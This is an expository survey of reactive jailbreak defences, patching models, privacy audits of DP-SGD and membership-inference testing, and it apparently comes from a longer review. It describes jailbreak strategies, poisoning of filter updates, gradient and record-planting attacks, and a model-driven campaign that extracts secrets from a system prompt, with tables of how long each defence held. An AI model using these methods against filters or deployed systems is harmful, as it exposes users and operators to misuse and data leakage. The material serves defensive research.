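Barth and colleagues' model of reactive defence assumes an informed attacker. She sees how the defender has divided the budget before she chooses each attack, because they reject security through obscurity. She needn't be rational, since the theorem covers every possible sequence of attacks. It also covers several attackers with different aims, whom they treat as one attacker choosing at random. The attacker's only real disadvantage is that she can't hide an attack after making it. A supporter of worst-case testing could accept all these assumptions and still disagree about how much the defender should do before deployment.

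The result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move the budget without penalty. Barth and colleagues give the theft of credit card numbers as an example of an attack that a company regrets but survives. Because they average over all rounds, the undefended first attack counts for only a thousandth of the average in a game of 1,000 rounds. That average would understate the harm if the first attack gave someone a working recipe for a nerve agent. Barth and colleagues accept that reacting is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks because the defender has no later round in which to use the lesson.

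The condition about the budget holds in security but not in much of privacy. A chatbot's operator can move engineers from one filter to another within a day, but a hospital that has published a model can't add noise to it afterwards, however much it learns from the first attack.

### One example of each jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested reactive defence on language models. They had seen defences with strong published results, including the technique behind Circuit Breakers, fail within hours of release. So they built the benchmark RapidResponseBench to test a more modest goal, which is to block jailbreaks similar to a few that a developer has already seen succeed.

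The benchmark contains six jailbreak strategies. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The other five are hiding the request in a programming task, encoding it, leading up to it over several turns, filling a long prompt with examples of compliance, and asking the model to give a warning instead of refusing. Each strategy has a variant that the developer hasn't seen, such as one that uses Morse code where the observed examples used a different encoding.

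All the responses start from what Peng and colleagues call proliferation. For each strategy, a language model studies the observed jailbreak and makes 1,000 attempts to imitate it with other harmful requests. The developer then uses the imitations, together with ordinary messages, in one of five ways:

- Regex blocks messages that match text patterns, which a language model writes to fit the jailbreaks.
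- Guard fine-tuning retrains the input filter, a small language model that screens each message.
- Embedding turns each message into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them.
- Guard few-shot shows the filter the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new message.
- Defence prompt adds a reminder to the user's message, worded to defeat the known jailbreaks.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kind more than 240-fold, averaged over three models including GPT-4o. Against the altered variants, it reduced the success rate more than 15-fold. Regex also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but it was much less effective against the variants.

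When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the observed jailbreaks alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting both the original strategies and their variants. With 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently.

### Harmless requests and attackers who adapt

Peng and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests, using WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT from which its creators had removed inappropriate ones. All five methods increased refusals, but guard fine-tuning did so only slightly, partly because the researchers adjusted the retrained filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on its training data the same as before. That data included other WildChat messages, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter may partly have learnt to recognise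 WildChat messages. People who send other kinds of harmless requests might see more refusals.

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if checking takes too long to stop the answer from reaching the user. They think rapid response works better against harms that require a jailbroken model for weeks, because the developer has time to block the jailbreak. The developer may also get a warning if people try out a jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before they use it for anything dangerous. They accept that rapid response may not be enough if a single answer can do great harm.

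Their benchmark is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt. It uses variants chosen in advance, so no attacker in it studies the updated filter and tries again. This makes it close to a static test, with the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues later exposed. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the response worked might design jailbreaks to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this danger, showing that an attacker who knows the update process can corrupt what the filter learns, so that it blocks harmless messages or lets jailbreaks through.

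### Reactive filters since 2024

Later systems try to automate more of the response. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags unfamiliar messages as possible jailbreaks and retrains on them. In tests with ten kinds of jailbreak, it needed a median of two updates to block a new kind completely. It also kept an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 85% on data like its original training data, compared with 80% for the established filter LlamaGuard after the same updates. Retraining can make a filter forget what it learnt earlier, and a developer who tests only the newest attack won't notice.

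*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents look up each message in databases of known attacks, which grow as the agents meet new ones. When the databases started empty, the system's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts on average. This isn't directly comparable with Peng and colleagues' single example, because the tests differ. A system that starts at 3.3% will at first miss most of the attacks it learns from, so its owner has to be able to tolerate those missed attacks.

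*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reactive filter that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, uses in a commercial product. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, research papers, security forums and their own tests, so they can often respond before anyone attacks a particular customer. They gather at least 30 examples before starting an update, which the company says takes 16 to 24 hours. AI models then write harmful and harmless messages in the new style. If the new jailbreak uses classical Chinese, for example, the training data also includes harmless requests in classical Chinese, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the language.

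Ming and colleagues found that a filter facing a new threat tends to err in one direction, either letting nearly everything through or blocking nearly everything on the subject. They therefore focus training on the kinds of message the current filter gets wrong. They also look for gaps that no jailbreak technique would reveal, such as plainly worded requests for help with illegal gambling. Their system detects conversations unlike anything in the training data and sends them to staff once it has found a group of at least 30 similar ones.

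Large AI developers combine reaction with defences built before release. In 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to prevent its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It described three parts: making the system harder to jailbreak, detecting jailbreaks that occur, and improving the defences over time. Anthropic lists measures including payments to people who report jailbreaks, contractors who watch forums and black markets, and several options for rapid response. According to Huang and colleagues, the safeguards use Peng and colleagues' framework. Anthropic also says it may change the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, as it learns from real use. The company doesn't rely on reaction alone to prevent weapons misuse, which is consistent with Barth and colleagues' condition about catastrophes.

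OpenAI takes a similar approach to prompt injection in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it hoped to stay ahead of attackers through rapid response (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI made at least one of its updates after its own automated testing found a new class of attacks, so it didn't have to wait for users to be attacked first.

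### How long until everything is fixed?

If a developer keeps finding and fixing attacks, it might eventually fix them all. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when this would happen. In the simplest version there are N possible attacks, and they make three assumptions about the developer:

- In every round, the developer has at least a probability p of finding each unfixed attack, whatever has happened before.
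- The developer fixes every attack it finds before the next round.
- No later update undoes an earlier fix.

A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − p)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, so it is at most N(1 − p)^t, which is no more than Ne^(−pt). Let δ be the risk of failure that the developer will accept. To bring the chance of a surviving attack down to δ, it is enough to continue for

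$$t\ge\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{p}$$

rounds. For 1,000 attacks, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 991 rounds.

In the formula, the number of attacks, N, affects the number of rounds much less than p does. A million attacks take 1,682 rounds when p is 0.01, but even 1,000 attacks take 9,904 rounds when p is 0.001. In practice, a large N makes a given p much harder to achieve. A developer with a 1% chance of finding each of a million attacks has to find 10,000 of them in the first round, on average, and no team that examines jailbreaks one at a time could keep up that pace.

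Majumdar and Chavan answer that one repair may stop a whole family of attacks. Suppose the developer tests one attack per round, chosen at random from 1,000. If each repair stops only the attack tested, stopping all of them takes about 7,485 rounds on average. Most of those rounds are spent on the last few attacks, because by then nearly every test picks an attack that the developer has already stopped. If the attacks instead form ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds. Peng and colleagues use imitations of one observed jailbreak to try to produce a repair that stops its whole family.

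Repairs needn't always work. If each attempt to fix a family succeeds only half the time, the limit on the expected time doubles, provided that failed attempts don't damage earlier fixes. The chance of discovery can also fall over time, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. If the developer has a 1/2 chance of finding an attack in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, it will eventually find the attack. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the attack has an even chance of surviving forever. The chances could fall this fast if a company gradually loses interest in testing an old product.

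Under the theorem, a discovery also counts as progress even if it comes from a successful attack on a user. If a developer learns of attacks only this way, each of the 1,000 has to succeed at least once before the developer can block it. With ten families, at least ten attacks would have to succeed. Majumdar and Chavan point out that their guarantee doesn't cover this initial harm.

The case for patching assumes that updates repair the defence, so developers have to check that they do. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of confirmed attacks and running every new version of a filter against all of them. Developers should also keep a list of harmless messages that the filter has to let through, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass.

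### New attacks every week

The set of possible attacks may keep growing. Longer conversations, for example, allow jailbreaks that wouldn't fit into a short prompt, and new tools give attackers more to misuse. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the developer will still eventually patch any given attack, as long as the developer keeps a fixed chance of finding it. But the developer may never have every attack patched at the same time.

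Suppose a new feature creates one new attack every Monday, and the developer fixes it every Friday. The system is vulnerable from Monday to Friday every week, even though a log of repairs would look excellent because no attack lasts longer than a week. If repairs take longer, unfixed attacks accumulate. If one new attack appears per round and each unfixed attack has a 1% chance of being found in each round, about 100 will be open at any time once the number levels off.

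This limits what the theorem implies about a product that is still changing. A developer could stop adding features and work through the remaining attacks, though most companies would be reluctant to. It could also add features more slowly or search harder for attacks. In this example, either halving the rate of new attacks or doubling the chance of discovery would reduce the number of open attacks to about 50.

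### Finding holes first or closing them faster

A developer with a limited budget must divide it between finding holes before attackers do and closing them quickly after an attack. Majumdar and Chavan study this choice using a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender chooses a discovery rate m and a repair rate μ. The attacker sees both rates, as an informed attacker would, and chooses how hard to search.

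The two sides then race to find the same hole. If the defender finds it first, nothing happens. If the attacker does, she profits from it until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average. The attacker gives up if

$$m\mu\ge\theta,\qquad \theta=\frac{v\,r}{c},$$

where v is what she earns per unit of time from an open hole, r is how productive her searching is, and c is what each unit of searching costs her. If mμ is below θ, she attacks, and her chance of winning the race is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

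The table shows what happens if θ is 4 and both rates start at 1. The last column is the chance of a break-in multiplied by its average length.

| Defender's choice | Chance of a break-in | Average length | Expected time open to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 29% | 1 | 0.29 |
| Repair twice as fast | 29% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Both twice as fast | 0% | – | 0 |

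Doubling the discovery rate reduces the chance of a break-in as much as doubling the repair rate, but faster repair also shortens the break-ins that still occur. The defender should therefore improve repair first if the two improvements cost the same. Improving discovery can still be the better choice if it is cheaper.

Faster repair doesn't always make break-ins rarer, because a defender who can repair quickly may spend less on discovery. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, a defender who could invest only in discovery had a 58% chance of a break-in. When the defender could also invest in repair, the best plan was to invest less in discovery and more in repair. The chance of a break-in stayed at 58%, so counting incidents would have shown no improvement, but the expected time open to the attacker fell from 0.58 to 0.25.

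In Majumdar and Chavan's example, when attacks were very cheap, the best plan was to spend all the extra money on repair, because prevention would have cost too much. Jailbreak attempts are cheap too, which may favour rapid response for chatbots. But they chose their numbers to illustrate the theory rather than estimating them from real attacks. The defender may also prefer to accept some attacks even if it could deter them all, because deterrence can cost more than the losses it would prevent.

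The case for fast repair assumes that the attacker's gains and the defender's losses both grow with time. This is reasonable for a spammer who needs a jailbroken model all week and loses most of his income if the developer blocks him on the first day. But an attacker who wants a patient's diagnosis or a single dangerous recipe gets everything at once, so repairing the hole afterwards takes nothing away from her. The repair rate then doesn't affect whether she is deterred; only the discovery rate does.

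## How far tests misstate real privacy leakage

Before a hospital publishes a model, it has to judge how much private data the model will leak. It can rely on ε, the limit on leakage proved for the training method, or attack the model and measure the leakage. The measured leakage is sometimes less than a tenth of the proven limit, and researchers disagree about which figure to believe. Some defences that looked safe in the usual tests exposed a few records almost completely.

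### A guessing game with two datasets

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a privacy audit as a game with three steps. First, an algorithm called the crafter picks two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Next, the trainer secretly picks one at random and trains a model on it. Finally, a second algorithm, the distinguisher, receives both datasets and whatever the test lets an attacker see of the model, and guesses which dataset the trainer used.

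A single guess can be right or wrong by chance, so the tester plays the game many times and counts the mistakes. The false positive rate (FP) is how often the tester guesses D′ when the trainer used D, and the false negative rate (FN) is how often the tester guesses D when the trainer used D′.

Differential privacy limits how low both rates can be. Take all the models for which the distinguisher would guess D′. Training on D′ produces one of them with probability 1 − FN, and training on D does so with probability FP. The definition therefore requires that 1 − FN be at most e^ε·FP + δ. The same reasoning about guesses of D gives a second condition, and together they say that

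$$FP+e^{\varepsilon}FN\ge 1-\delta,\qquad FN+e^{\varepsilon}FP\ge 1-\delta .$$

(The 2021 paper prints both inequality signs the wrong way round, but its formula for ε is correct.) Solving for ε gives the audit's result:

$$\varepsilon\ge\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-FP}{FN},\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-FN}{FP},\;0\right\}.$$

The tester estimates the error rates from a limited number of runs, so to be safe she replaces each estimate with the highest value compatible with her results, usually at 95% confidence. She should also choose the distinguisher's cut-off on one set of runs and measure its errors on another, as *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) requires. Otherwise the measured errors may be low only because the cut-off happened to suit those runs.

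### Seventeen hits and two false alarms

In the weakest of their tests, Nasr and colleagues used a random CIFAR-10 photograph as the extra record. The distinguisher measured only how well the finished model fitted that photograph, and guessed D′ if the fit was good. The trainer used DP-SGD with a proven ε of 4.

The distinguisher detected the photograph in 1.7% of the runs that included it and wrongly reported it in 0.2% of the runs that didn't. The ratio of these rates is 8.5, so the point estimate of ε is ln 8.5, or about 2.1. But in 1,000 runs with each dataset, these rates amount to only 17 correct detections and two false alarms. The true rates could be as close as 0.99% and 0.72%, a ratio of less than 1.4. Allowing for this uncertainty, the paper reports a lower bound on ε of 0.31.

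About half of the gap between 4 and 0.31 therefore comes from the small number of runs. Even if a distinguisher made no mistakes in 1,000 runs with each dataset, its true error rates could be as high as 0.37%, so the formula could not give more than 5.60. The researchers also tested models with a proven ε of 10, which no attack could have confirmed with so few runs. Showing an ε of 8 this way would take about 11,000 runs with each dataset without a mistake, and these experiments had already taken 3,000 hours on graphics processors.

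### Six attackers

Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker more power in stages, to find out which of the assumptions behind DP-SGD's guarantee matter:

1. With API access, the attacker can only query the finished model about a random record. On the MNIST digits she did little better than chance, perhaps because the digits are so alike that one more hardly changes the model.
2. With a poisoned record, she designs the extra record herself. She trains shadow models and alters an image until they fit it badly, so that a model trained on it will behave differently from one that wasn't. This raised the measured leakage on all three datasets, the third being Purchase, a collection of online shopping records.
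3. With intermediate models, she also sees the model as it develops during training. This helped only slightly. On Purchase, with a proven ε of 2, she reached 0.25.
4. With adaptive poisoning, she replaces the malicious record with a new one at each step, which raised that figure to 0.37.
5. With gradient access, she inserts a gradient of her own instead of a record. She finds parameters that training hardly changes, pushes half of them up and half down, and later looks for this watermark. This worked consistently better than the earlier attacks, and reached about 0.3 at a proven ε of 1.
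6. With control of the dataset, she also chooses all the other records. She labels random images with whatever the untrained model already predicts, so that they barely affect training, and sets the learning rate to zero. At a proven ε of 4, she reached 3.6.

The proof for DP-SGD covers every dataset and every learning rate, so it has to allow for the last attacker, even though that attacker is unrealistic because a model with a learning rate of zero learns nothing.

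All six distinguishers received both datasets, so every attacker was an informed adversary, though the first did not use the other records. Leakage rose mainly when the attacker could change more of the training, and seeing more of it added little. In these tests, control over training also raised leakage more than knowledge of the other records did, although critics of the informed adversary usually object to that knowledge.

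The paper's results section describes a significant improvement from the malicious dataset, but its conclusion calls the difference marginal. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports that the 2021 method measured an ε below 1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 data when the proven ε was 8, even with malicious gradients. For that method, at least, the malicious dataset seems to have mattered a great deal.

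### A pessimistic guarantee or a weak attack

A result such as 0.31 can mean either that the guarantee overstates the leakage or that the attack was weak. Some researchers whose attacks failed had assumed the first explanation and trained models with an ε of 100,000, which guarantees almost no privacy.

The sixth attacker's result rules out the first explanation for DP-SGD in general. Because that attack extracts 3.6 of a possible 4, a better proof can't lower the guarantee by much unless it assumes a weaker attacker. Nasr and colleagues left both explanations open for a developer who releases only the finished model. They expected better attacks to narrow the gap but thought it was too large to close entirely.

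### Reading ε from a bell curve

Two years later, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, 2023) measured leakage close to the proven maximum on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Their attacker still inserted gradients and saw every training step, but no longer controlled the dataset. Much of the improvement came from better statistical methods.

The guarantee has to hold even for very rare outcomes, and the usual formula can confirm a large ε only if the tester observes some of them. But DP-SGD adds noise from a normal distribution, whose rare outcomes a tester can predict from its common ones. In each step, the distinguisher's measurement comes from one of two bell curves of equal width, one for training with the inserted gradient and one for training without it. The tester only has to estimate the distance between their centres, in standard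 deviations:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-FP)-\Phi^{-1}(FN),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. She can then calculate the ε that corresponds to this distance.

Suppose a distinguisher has a false-positive rate of 23% and a false-negative rate of 69%. The usual formula gives an ε of ln(0.31/0.23), or about 0.3. The new formula gives μ = 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.9 if δ is 1 in 100,000. The usual formula makes the attack look weak, even though no attacker could do noticeably better against a method with that much noise.

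In the artificial setting of 2021, the usual formula needed 100 million observations to come close to the proven ε, while the new one needed 1,000. The tester can also collect an observation at each training step, so two training runs are enough. On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 8, Nasr and colleagues measured 7.09, or 5.80 with a more cautious method for the confidence limits. With that method, the usual formula gave 3.63.

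The result shows that ordinary data offer little protection against an attacker with this much access, and that the low figures of 2021 were due in large part to weak testing. However, the researchers measured individual steps and calculated the whole run's leakage from them, which is valid only for an attacker who sees every step. They also chose the cut-off on the same runs they used to measure the errors. They acknowledge that this makes the bound technically invalid, but argue that the choice hardly matters with normally distributed noise.

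A participant in federated learning may have such access if the system lets her send any gradient. Even if she can only contribute records, the 2023 audit found nearly as much leakage as the proven limit allows for values of ε below 10, at least with one type of network. In these cases, the guarantee describes the risk fairly accurately.

Most developers train on their own computers and release only the finished model. To test this case, the researchers trained 1,000 models with a planted image and 1,000 without it. The proven limit on ε was 8, but they measured an ε of about 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and less with other data or another network. They detected no leakage on images made of random pixels.

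### Choosing the starting weights

*Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, by Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), narrowed the remaining gap for finished models. The attacker plants one record, chooses the weights training starts from, and sees only the final model. The privacy proof for DP-SGD allows this choice of weights because it holds for any starting weights.

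"Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning" trained a model without privacy protection on similar data, then used it as the starting point for private training. This model already fitted ordinary records well, so their gradients were small and the planted record's gradient stood out. At a proven ε of 10, this starting point raised the measured ε from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.41 to 6.48 on MNIST. With only 1,000 training records, the measured ε on CIFAR-10 reached 6.95.

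The table compares the main results. The second row uses an artificial dataset and the others use CIFAR-10.

| Audit | What the attacker can do | Proven ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Query the finished model about a random record | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Choose the dataset, insert gradients, see every step | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Insert gradients, see every step | 8 | 7.09 |
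| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Plant a record, use the finished model | 8 | About 1.6 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024 | Plant a record, use the finished model | 10 | 0.69 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024 | The same, and choose the starting weights | 10 | 4.96 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024 | Plant a record, use a finished model with only its last layer trained privately | 10 | 7.69 |

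The last row is the most worrying for developers. Many of them train only the last layer of a public model on private data, because this reduces accuracy less. The attacker reached 7.69 without choosing the starting weights and 8.30 when she chose them. Someone who publishes a model for others to build on could choose those weights in practice.

Reading these values of ε as the usual risk overestimates the leak, because a large ε mostly reflects the rare runs in which the attacker gets lucky. In the audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, every training step used the whole dataset, so the bell-curve calculation applies directly. With δ at 1 in 100,000, an ε of 10 corresponds to a μ of 2, and the best possible attacker guesses correctly 84% of the time, whereas the bare inequality would allow 99.995%. A measured ε of 4.96 corresponds to 71%, and 0.69 to 54%, hardly better than a coin toss.

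### How much of the gap is real

*It's Our Loss* (2024) shows that there can be no general proof that releasing only the finished model makes it more private. The paper constructs a loss function for which the existing privacy guarantee is tight even if the attacker sees only the finished model. Nobody would train a useful model with that function, but any better guarantee for finished models has to rest on an assumption about the loss function. For neural networks, nobody has found an assumption that is both realistic and strong enough.

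*Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (2024) notes that other audits of finished models came close to the proven ε only under special assumptions, such as a worst-case loss function, hand-designed gradients or known starting parameters. It also finds that a substantial gap remains when the attacker can only query the model through an API. The reconstruction attacks on image classifiers also failed when the attacker didn't know the starting parameters. The proven ε therefore probably far overstates the leak from a model that a developer trains from a secret random start and keeps on its own servers.

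By 2026, audits could come within about 30% of the proven ε in several threat models, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). But almost all of these audits had attacked plain DP-SGD, so Modi and colleagues added a filter to it that removes unusual records during training. The filter scores each record using the current private model instead of comparing records directly, which lets them prove that it leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged.

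The measured ε fell to about zero in some tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. The filter still reduced the measured leakage when the researchers tried every kind of planted record they knew of, including some they designed specifically to evade it. They accept that they still can't tell whether the filtered method is more private than the proof guarantees or the audits miss some leakage.

The history of security testing is a reason for caution about Modi and colleagues' proposal that developers aim for a low measured ε. A developer who does so will tend to find methods that pass existing audits, whether or not they would pass a new one. Modi and colleagues expect other researchers to respond with stronger attacks, and the proven ε still limits the damage if those attacks succeed. They also found that the filter can make a model somewhat worse for minority groups, whose records may look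 unusual, though the effect was mild if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

### Audits that catch mistakes

The attacker's realism matters much less when a tester uses an audit to look for programming errors. The privacy guarantee is supposed to hold against unrealistic attackers too, so if the tester measures an ε above the proven one, the proof or the program must be wrong (apart from the small risk of a statistical fluke). *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) uses this comparison to test privacy claims.

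Nasr and colleagues planted three errors in programs that claimed an ε of 1.27. In the first, the program clipped the average gradient instead of clipping each record's gradient before averaging, and the audit measured an ε above 35. In the second, the random number generator could produce only 100 different sets of noise. An official example for JAX, a widely used software library, had contained a similar mistake, a reused random seed. In the third, the program added too little noise, and the audit detected the error even though the true ε was only 1.57. The usual formula did not detect the second and third errors.

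A weak attacker would have missed all but the worst of these errors. But a strong audit that finds no violation doesn't show that a program is correct. For example, the 2023 audit would probably miss a bias in how a program selected its training batches. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* calls finding no violation inconclusive and says that it never certifies privacy.

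### Averages that hide the worst case

Many developers avoid DP-SGD because its noise makes models less accurate, and instead use defences with no proof of privacy. They usually test these defences by running membership inference on a whole dataset and reporting how many records the attacker identifies. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that this kind of test can make a very leaky defence look private.

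An extreme example is "name and shame", a program that announces whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. If a tester runs an attack on 50,000 people, the share of members it detects can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000. The defence would easily pass the test, and would look better still if more people were added, but the person it names would have no privacy.

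Ordinary models have a milder form of this problem. Aerni and colleagues attacked models trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. For each photograph, the attacker trains shadow models with and without it, fits a bell curve to each group's scores, and checks which curve better matches the real model's score. With the cut-off set to falsely flag 0.1% of the photographs that weren't in the training data, the attack detected 4% of those that were, across the whole dataset.

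They then measured the risk to each photograph separately, using 20,000 models. For the most vulnerable photograph, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time at the same false-positive rate. With an ε of 10, the form of DP-SGD that Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited would limit any attacker's success rate to about 14%.

A company that wants to know how many people it exposes can use the 4%, which comes to about 1,000 of the 25,000 training photographs, with some 25 false alarms. The average is of very little use to one of those people who wants to know whether an attacker can identify her. *ImpMIA* (2025) similarly notes that overall accuracy scores can look modest even if an attack reliably identifies a few people.

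The most vulnerable photographs were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled as a truck, a bird on a car, or a boat on land. A model can't learn from other photographs that a picture of a person is a "truck", so it gives that answer only if it has memorised the example. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) also found that outliers were especially vulnerable, even in models that didn't overfit.

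### Five defences tested again

Training 20,000 models for every test would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. Mislabelled photographs worked well as canaries for ordinary training, and 64 models were enough. Using the 500 most vulnerable real photographs instead would have given a detection rate of 63%, because the risk falls off quickly after the first few.

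They tested five methods, adapting the attack and the canaries to each:

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident and scrambles its confidence scores, keeping only the order of its answers. The standard attack detected 2.1% of ordinary records. An attack that ignored the scores and checked whether the model recognised shifted and mirrored copies of the image did almost three times as well.
- RelaxLoss stops the model from fitting its training data too closely.
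- DFKD trains the released model only on synthetic images, which a generator produces with the help of a model trained on the private data. It looked like one of the most private methods on average, but the attack detected 72.2% of mislabelled canaries.
- Self-supervised learning learns mainly from images without labels, so wrong labels had little effect. Photographs from a different collection made better canaries, and an attacker with access to the model's internals detected up to 65% of them.
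- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. The released model then learns about each record only from models that hadn't seen it.

SELENA came with a proof that its group of models reveals nothing about a record when someone queries them on that record alone. But if the data contain a near-copy, models trained on the mislabelled original will pass on its wrong label when queried on the copy. Detection rose from 13.8% for isolated mislabelled canaries to 52.7% for those that could have a duplicate in the training data. Related records caused the same problem for the clinic's family of ten. Aerni and colleagues found near-copies in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's developers had thought them unlikely in practice.

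Across the five methods, the new tests found between two and more than 50 times as much leakage as tests on average records. Most of the difference came from the choice of target, and the attacker's knowledge of the other records seems to have mattered little. The researchers put the same 49,500 photographs in every model's training data, including that of the attacker's shadow models, which made her almost an informed adversary. They checked whether this had helped her and found a negligible effect.

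They also tested DP-SGD with so little noise that its proven ε was above 3,000, which guarantees almost no privacy. Yet HAMP, the most private of the five methods, leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD at slightly lower accuracy. In this experiment, the attack extracted far less from DP-SGD than the proof allowed, while average-case tests greatly understated what it could extract from the other methods. When the researchers reduced the noise further to reach about 92% accuracy, DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable protection either.

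These results all come from one dataset of small photographs, and nobody seems to have repeated the five case studies on medical or financial records. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) also recommends that testers concentrate on the most vulnerable records, but notes that finding the single most vulnerable one by its detection rate at a low false-alarm rate would take an impractical number of shadow models. It suggests a measure that needs fewer models but might miss rare leaks.

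A developer who finds the most exposed records can't solve the problem by deleting them. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) notes that deletion often exposes other records that had seemed safe, an effect researchers call the privacy onion effect. For example, if the photograph of a boat on land is deleted, the model may then have to memorise the next most unusual photograph.

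## Whether real attackers acquire the knowledge they lack

Shannon predicted that the enemy would find out the system in the long run, but he didn't say how long that would take. If an attacker can learn how a safety filter works in an afternoon, giving her that knowledge in a test only saves the tester an afternoon. But if it would take her ten years, the developer can reasonably count her ignorance as part of the defence. The time depends largely on whether she reads what developers publish, benefits from a leak, queries the system, or practises on a similar one.

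### What developers publish

Attackers can learn how many defences work with little effort, by reading what has been published. Nasr and colleagues gave the model that wrote their attacks the methodology section of each defence's paper, which any attacker could have downloaded. Companies also publish a good deal about their defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic screens the inputs and outputs of its chat models, but omits some details for security. Someone who attacks that system can therefore know its general design from the start and lack only the omitted details.

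When a developer releases a model's weights, attackers also get the details of the model. They can then retrain it and experiment on their own computers, where nobody can limit or watch them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed whether filtering the training data of open protein models can make them safer. It found that filtering was effective, but that the effect might not last once someone fine-tunes the model.

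Publication helps privacy attackers less. It may give them a model's starting weights, which mattered a great deal in the reconstruction experiments, but no hospital publishes all but one of its patients' files, so an outsider would need a breach or an insider to get them. Real attackers are therefore much less likely to resemble the informed adversary of privacy research than an attacker who has read a filter's design. The case for testing against this adversary has to rest on the other arguments, such as the difficulty of listing what outsiders know.

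### Leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) lists several leaks of hidden information. In 2023, someone got Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model), which included its code name, Sydney. The system prompt of Snapchat's My AI was exposed the same year. In 2026, Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaked 1.5 million access tokens, some of them OpenAI keys in plain text.

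At least one item on the list, the Bing prompt, came out because someone questioned the model, so it belongs with the evidence on querying. The list also can't show how often secrets leak, since nobody records the ones that stay secret. But Kerckhoffs's worry about systems held by many people applies to a filter's design, which dozens of engineers and contractors may know.

### Learning from refusals

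Deep and colleagues tested how much an attacker can learn by questioning a system. They hid three secrets, including an authentication token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model tried to extract them. It sent ten messages per round, kept the five that had worked best, and rewrote them based on the replies. In all, it made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

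The table shows how long each defence lasted before the attacker got all or nearly all of the hidden information.

| Defence | Rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 | 840 |
| Instructions that rank the system prompt above the user | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
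| All of these together | Only fragments in 500 | 5,000 |
| Output filter, alone or with all the others | No leak in 500 | 5,000 per run |

At one message every ten seconds, the longest successful attack would take less than eight hours. The attacker typically got nothing or a few harmless phrases for many rounds, then nearly everything in a single reply. A tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have thought most of these defences fairly sound.

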